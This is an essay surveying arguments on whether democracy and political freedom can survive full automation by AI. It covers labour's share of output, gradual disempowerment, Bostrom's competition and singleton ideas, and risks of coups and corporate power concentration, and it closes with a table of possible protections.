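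*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that full automation would give the rich less need for the public and more reason to fear its votes. Peasants can divide a landowner's estate and go on farming it, but workers who divided a car factory would wreck it, so industrial voters had reason to ask for milder redistribution. In a fully automated economy, most people would live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, and voters could take much more from the rich without stopping the machines.

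Garfinkel also points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred, roughly as long as it lasted in ancient Greece. He thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not. The historical record is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because almost all of it comes from farming societies, and because new trends can last, as the rise of the state did. His economic argument is a better reason to expect a reversal.

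### Losing influence by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has to plan any of this. People influence governments and companies on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions can't run without them. About 60 per cent of American output goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output.

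AI could reduce this influence through a series of sensible decisions. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors did. Workers then have less money to spend, so other companies make less of what workers want. An army automates to keep up with a foreign one, and a ministry automates to save money. Companies use their profits to lobby against rules that would slow automation. No one seizes power, and elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI advice that neither they nor the voters can check.

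Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep some of their goodwill. If citizens depend on government payments instead, the government gains leverage over them, at a time when it also needs them less as soldiers and officials.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. In many democracies they live largely on public money and produce little, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. So votes can protect people who are not economically useful. But pensioners rely on judges, soldiers and officials to uphold election results, and AI might take over those jobs.

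*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while people still did half the work, they would keep much of their influence. This criticism concerns how likely the outcome is, and does not show that people would keep their influence if machines did almost everything.

Bostrom made a more general argument in a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution. When many groups compete and nobody can restrain them all, those that spend resources on things they value for their own sake fall behind those that spend everything on growth. The result could be a highly productive world where nobody enjoys anything. Even the rulers lose in this scenario, because a ruler who allows his people leisure or privacy falls behind one who doesn't.

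Suppose two countries start out equal. One reinvests everything it can and grows 20 per cent a year, while the other spends more on what its people value and grows 15 per cent. After 50 years the first country's economy is more than eight times the size of the second's, and the second has about 11 per cent of their combined output. But the second is about 1,000 times richer than when it began. Its smaller share is a serious problem only if the other country can conquer it or push it out of the markets for land, energy and materials.

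A free country could therefore survive this competition if defence became much easier than attack, or if the competitors agreed on limits and could enforce them. Bostrom's main answer was a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making body for the whole world, which could range from a democratic world government to a dictatorship.

### How much of the advantage would be left

Simple arithmetic shows why the share of work done by people matters. Suppose that freedom raises the output of human labour by 20 per cent and makes no difference to machines. The gain to the whole economy is

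labour's share of output × 20 per cent.

Freedom adds 12 per cent when labour accounts for 60 per cent of output, but only 1 per cent when labour accounts for 5 per cent. The larger advantage might matter in a long contest between equals, but a small difference in the supply of chips would outweigh the smaller one.

Freedom may also raise machines' output through competition, or lower it if residents can block data centres and companies are barred from using private data. The table shows the total effect of freedom on output in three cases, still assuming that freedom makes human labour 20 per cent more productive.

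| Labour's share of output | Freedom lowers machine output by 5% | Freedom doesn't affect machine output | Freedom raises machine output by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10% | +12% | +16% |
| 30% | +2.5% | +6% | +13% |
| 5% | −3.75% | +1% | +10.5% |

Freedom brings an economic advantage in every column when labour accounts for 60 per cent of output, but when labour's share is 5 per cent, whether it does so depends almost entirely on how freedom affects machines.

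Small effects on growth could matter more than any of these figures. If a free country's automated economy grew 20 per cent a year and an equally large unfree one grew 19 per cent, the free one would be about 23 per cent larger after 25 years.

Labour's share may not fall to 5 per cent. If a few jobs still needed people, those jobs could become very well paid and keep the share high. If the share did fall, workers might get little warning from their wages. In an illustration that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before machines have taken over every task. Workers in such an economy would do well until shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

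### Does freedom make machines more productive?

Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the fullest case that freedom will still be an advantage once machines do the work. In *Liberalism Forever*, they defend markets under democratic government as the best arrangement even after advanced AI and the settlement of space. They point out that Karl Marx saw industry pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis. Instead, free countries built welfare states and broke up monopolies, and wages rose far above the level of his time.

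Like Hayek, they doubt that a planner could do without prices, even with AI. They also expect competition to keep rewarding whoever finds a better use for a machine. Early control of a resource may not last, because an owner who hoards it gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once dominated American oil, but it does not today.

The comparison with Marx's time assumes part of what is in dispute. Nineteenth-century workers won reforms partly because they could stop the factories by striking and because governments wanted them in the army. Workers replaced by machines would have neither advantage. The US government was also much stronger than Standard Oil when it broke up the company in 1911. Goldstein and Salib accept that free institutions would need updating, perhaps radically. For example, if AI systems could vote, somebody could win an election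 by making copies of them.

China has markets without democracy, so evidence that competition makes machines more productive would not by itself favour political freedom. Free speech and independent courts would have to add something beyond what markets provide. They might help correct errors, since an automated economy could repeat one mistake in many places before a frightened official admitted it. They might also attract customers, because a foreign hospital may prefer an AI supplier whose government has to answer to judges. However, customers lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 before any judge had considered the matter.

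Industries that already employ few people can help test whether freedom's advantage depends on human labour. If freedom helps an economy mainly through its workers, free countries should have a large advantage in industries that need many workers and hardly any in oil refining or electricity generation. If it helps through competition and the correction of errors, the advantage should be about as large in both kinds of industry. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company of an absolute monarchy, has a reputation for efficiency. Venezuela's state oil company lost much of its expertise when the government dismissed about 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002 and 2003.

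Automated factories will allow a cleaner comparison of free and authoritarian countries, because economists could study plants in both that use the same machines. They could measure how much each plant produces, how quickly its managers admit and repair faults, and how soon they replace a bad design. They would need to separate the effects of political freedom from those of private ownership, perhaps by comparing private firms in both kinds of country.

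Even if freedom clearly makes a country richer, the people who run it may gain more by ending it. Suppose a free economy produces 110 and its most powerful people receive a fifth of that, or 22. If they could abolish elections, produce 100 and keep half, they would have 50. In the past, an economy of frightened and badly educated workers might have produced so much less that freedom was the better choice even for the powerful. Once machines do the work, it might not be, unless a rival country threatened them. Goldstein and Salib therefore have a stronger answer to the fear that free countries will fall behind than to the fear that their own leaders will end their freedom.

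### When winning itself concentrates power

The changes described so far would probably take years, but in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman describe one that might happen much faster. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat a rival great power would give whoever controlled it the same advantage at home. That would make a coup much easier, whether the controller was one company, the leader of a government project or part of the security services.

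Katzke and Futerman see this as the last of three barriers to a real victory. The winning country would have to avoid a war with rivals who feared it, keep control of the AI, and then remain a democracy. Katzke and Futerman give no odds, but if the country had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of getting past each barrier, it would have only about a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three. If remaining a democracy proved impossible, they think the best remaining hope would be an enlightened despot.

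*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes a slower concentration of power that doesn't require a decisive weapon. In this scenario, governments that fear falling behind give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use their advantage to buy up firms in energy, logistics and other industries, and security concerns then draw them into partnership with the state. Such companies could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The accord that six leading companies signed with the president in 2026 gives the scenario some support. But Anthropic also fought the Pentagon in court, which would be unlikely if the companies had merged with the security state.

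Power is less likely to become concentrated if AI improves gradually and many organisations have it. A laboratory whose newest system could do the work of three older ones would struggle to overpower rivals who could run ten older systems for every new one. The danger is greatest when progress is so fast that a new system can defeat all copies of the previous one combined.

An AI that refused to help with a coup could protect democracy, but anyone able to retrain it could remove that protection. If nobody can retrain it, any mistake in its principles becomes permanent. Governments may also not want such a system. The Pentagon insisted in 2026 that its suppliers accept "any lawful use", which lets government officials decide what is lawful, at least until a court rules.

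### What a free society could protect in advance

A government that is too weak can also destroy freedom. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the "narrow corridor" idea of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which holds that liberty lasts only where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that crushes society a despotic Leviathan and one that can't govern an absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.

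AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. On one side, it would make surveillance cheap and allow the state to enforce every rule perfectly, including rules that legislators wrote expecting officers to overlook trivial breaches. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which human drivers often do and police mostly ignore. On the other, companies and private groups could use AI to hide their finances, invent false identities and carry out more transactions than any regulator could follow.

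Bullock and colleagues want governments to use AGI, because a state that could not keep up would lose its citizens' confidence. They want people to oversee AGI's decisions, and they favour methods that let officials analyse data without seeing private details. They also want citizens to be able to inspect the algorithms that govern them. Their example is Community Notes on the social network X, where a correction appears under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The corridor is hard to use as a guide because nobody can measure its width, so a country may not know that it has left until it is hard to return.

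In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their authoritarian opponents. He ruled out using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He thought fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy had legitimate uses but needed strict controls, because a few people could use them to take power. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that such limits would have to be set in law, because one company's terms could not enforce them once other suppliers replaced it.

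Some protections cost a country little in a contest with its rivals, while others are hard to keep unless the rivals adopt them too.

| Protection | What it preserves | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI mass surveillance and propaganda at home | Opposition, protest and a free press | Very little |
| Police officers who can refuse orders | A check on a ruler who ignores elections | Very little |
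| Soldiers who approve each use of force | The same check in the armed forces | Yes, if machines that act alone win battles |
| Shares in AI companies for every citizen | Income that officials can't easily withdraw | Only if owners can move abroad |
| Breaking up dominant AI companies | Several centres of power | Partly, because size helps to pay for training |
| Limits on the speed of AI development | Time to adopt the other protections | Yes, once the slowdown uses up the lead |

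Even the ban on surveillance has some downside. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms with access to rich police data went on to release more commercial products. But a free country can give up those extra products without weakening its defences much.

Shares would protect people better than a state payment, because a government needs more than a change in the budget to take away property. Even a democracy can cut such a payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld his decision. However, small shareholders may receive profits without having any say, as at Anthropic.

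These protections would be easier to win while workers can still strike and governments still need soldiers. Norway's experience suggests that it is better to have strong institutions before the money arrives. But a constitution only works if people or machines will enforce it. Bostrom's idea of shared cryptographic keys for data centres could work inside one country, with courts and the legislature each holding some of the keys to the government's most powerful systems. A president would then need more than his own staff to use those systems against the public.

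Protections that depend on rivals require some confidence in what the rivals will do. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, two countries get 10 each if both hold back from superintelligence and 1 each if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever

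p > 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

The result depends on a small prize for racing alone. If the prize were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back before it held back too. Katzke and Futerman keep the prize small because they expect even a winner to risk war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. A leader who expected to hold the power himself might not count the end of democracy as a loss.

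They also think countries could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That is doubtful at present, since the leading companies sell general models to the public and use the same models and data centres to work towards superintelligence.

### Companies, groups and dictators

Employees have sometimes restrained AI companies as citizens restrain governments. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Both times the employees succeeded because the company could not replace them, but a company whose AI did most of the research could ignore such pressure.

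Automation may suit companies better than free societies in this respect, since a company can remain the same kind of organisation without a large staff. It could also change the balance of power between companies and the state. If five AI companies provided half of a government's revenue, their threats to move abroad would carry great weight, and the government would have a strong reason to either please them or take them over. Carvalho therefore sees competition policy as a critical protection. Smaller companies would have less power over the state but would face more pressure to cut spending on safety, as in Bostrom's argument about competition.

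Decentralised groups have no ruler who could stop needing the members, but the members mostly contribute computing power. If AI agents did the remaining work of writing code and checking results, influence would depend on owning chips even more than it does now, and people with good ideas but no hardware would have little to offer.

Decentralised groups counter concentrated power by putting capable AI in many hands. They also make Bostrom's competition harder to stop, since nobody could make thousands of independent groups accept the same limits. A singleton could end the competition but would put all the power in one place. Bullock and colleagues' corridor lies between the two, and a country might need both a government strong enough to restrain the groups and groups strong enough to restrain the government.

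An authoritarian ruler would gain a good deal from automating his army and police. He would no longer need soldiers who might refuse his orders, and generals and police chiefs who no longer commanded people could not easily overthrow him. But until AI could also train and maintain the machines, he would depend on a small team of engineers who could disobey him without his noticing.
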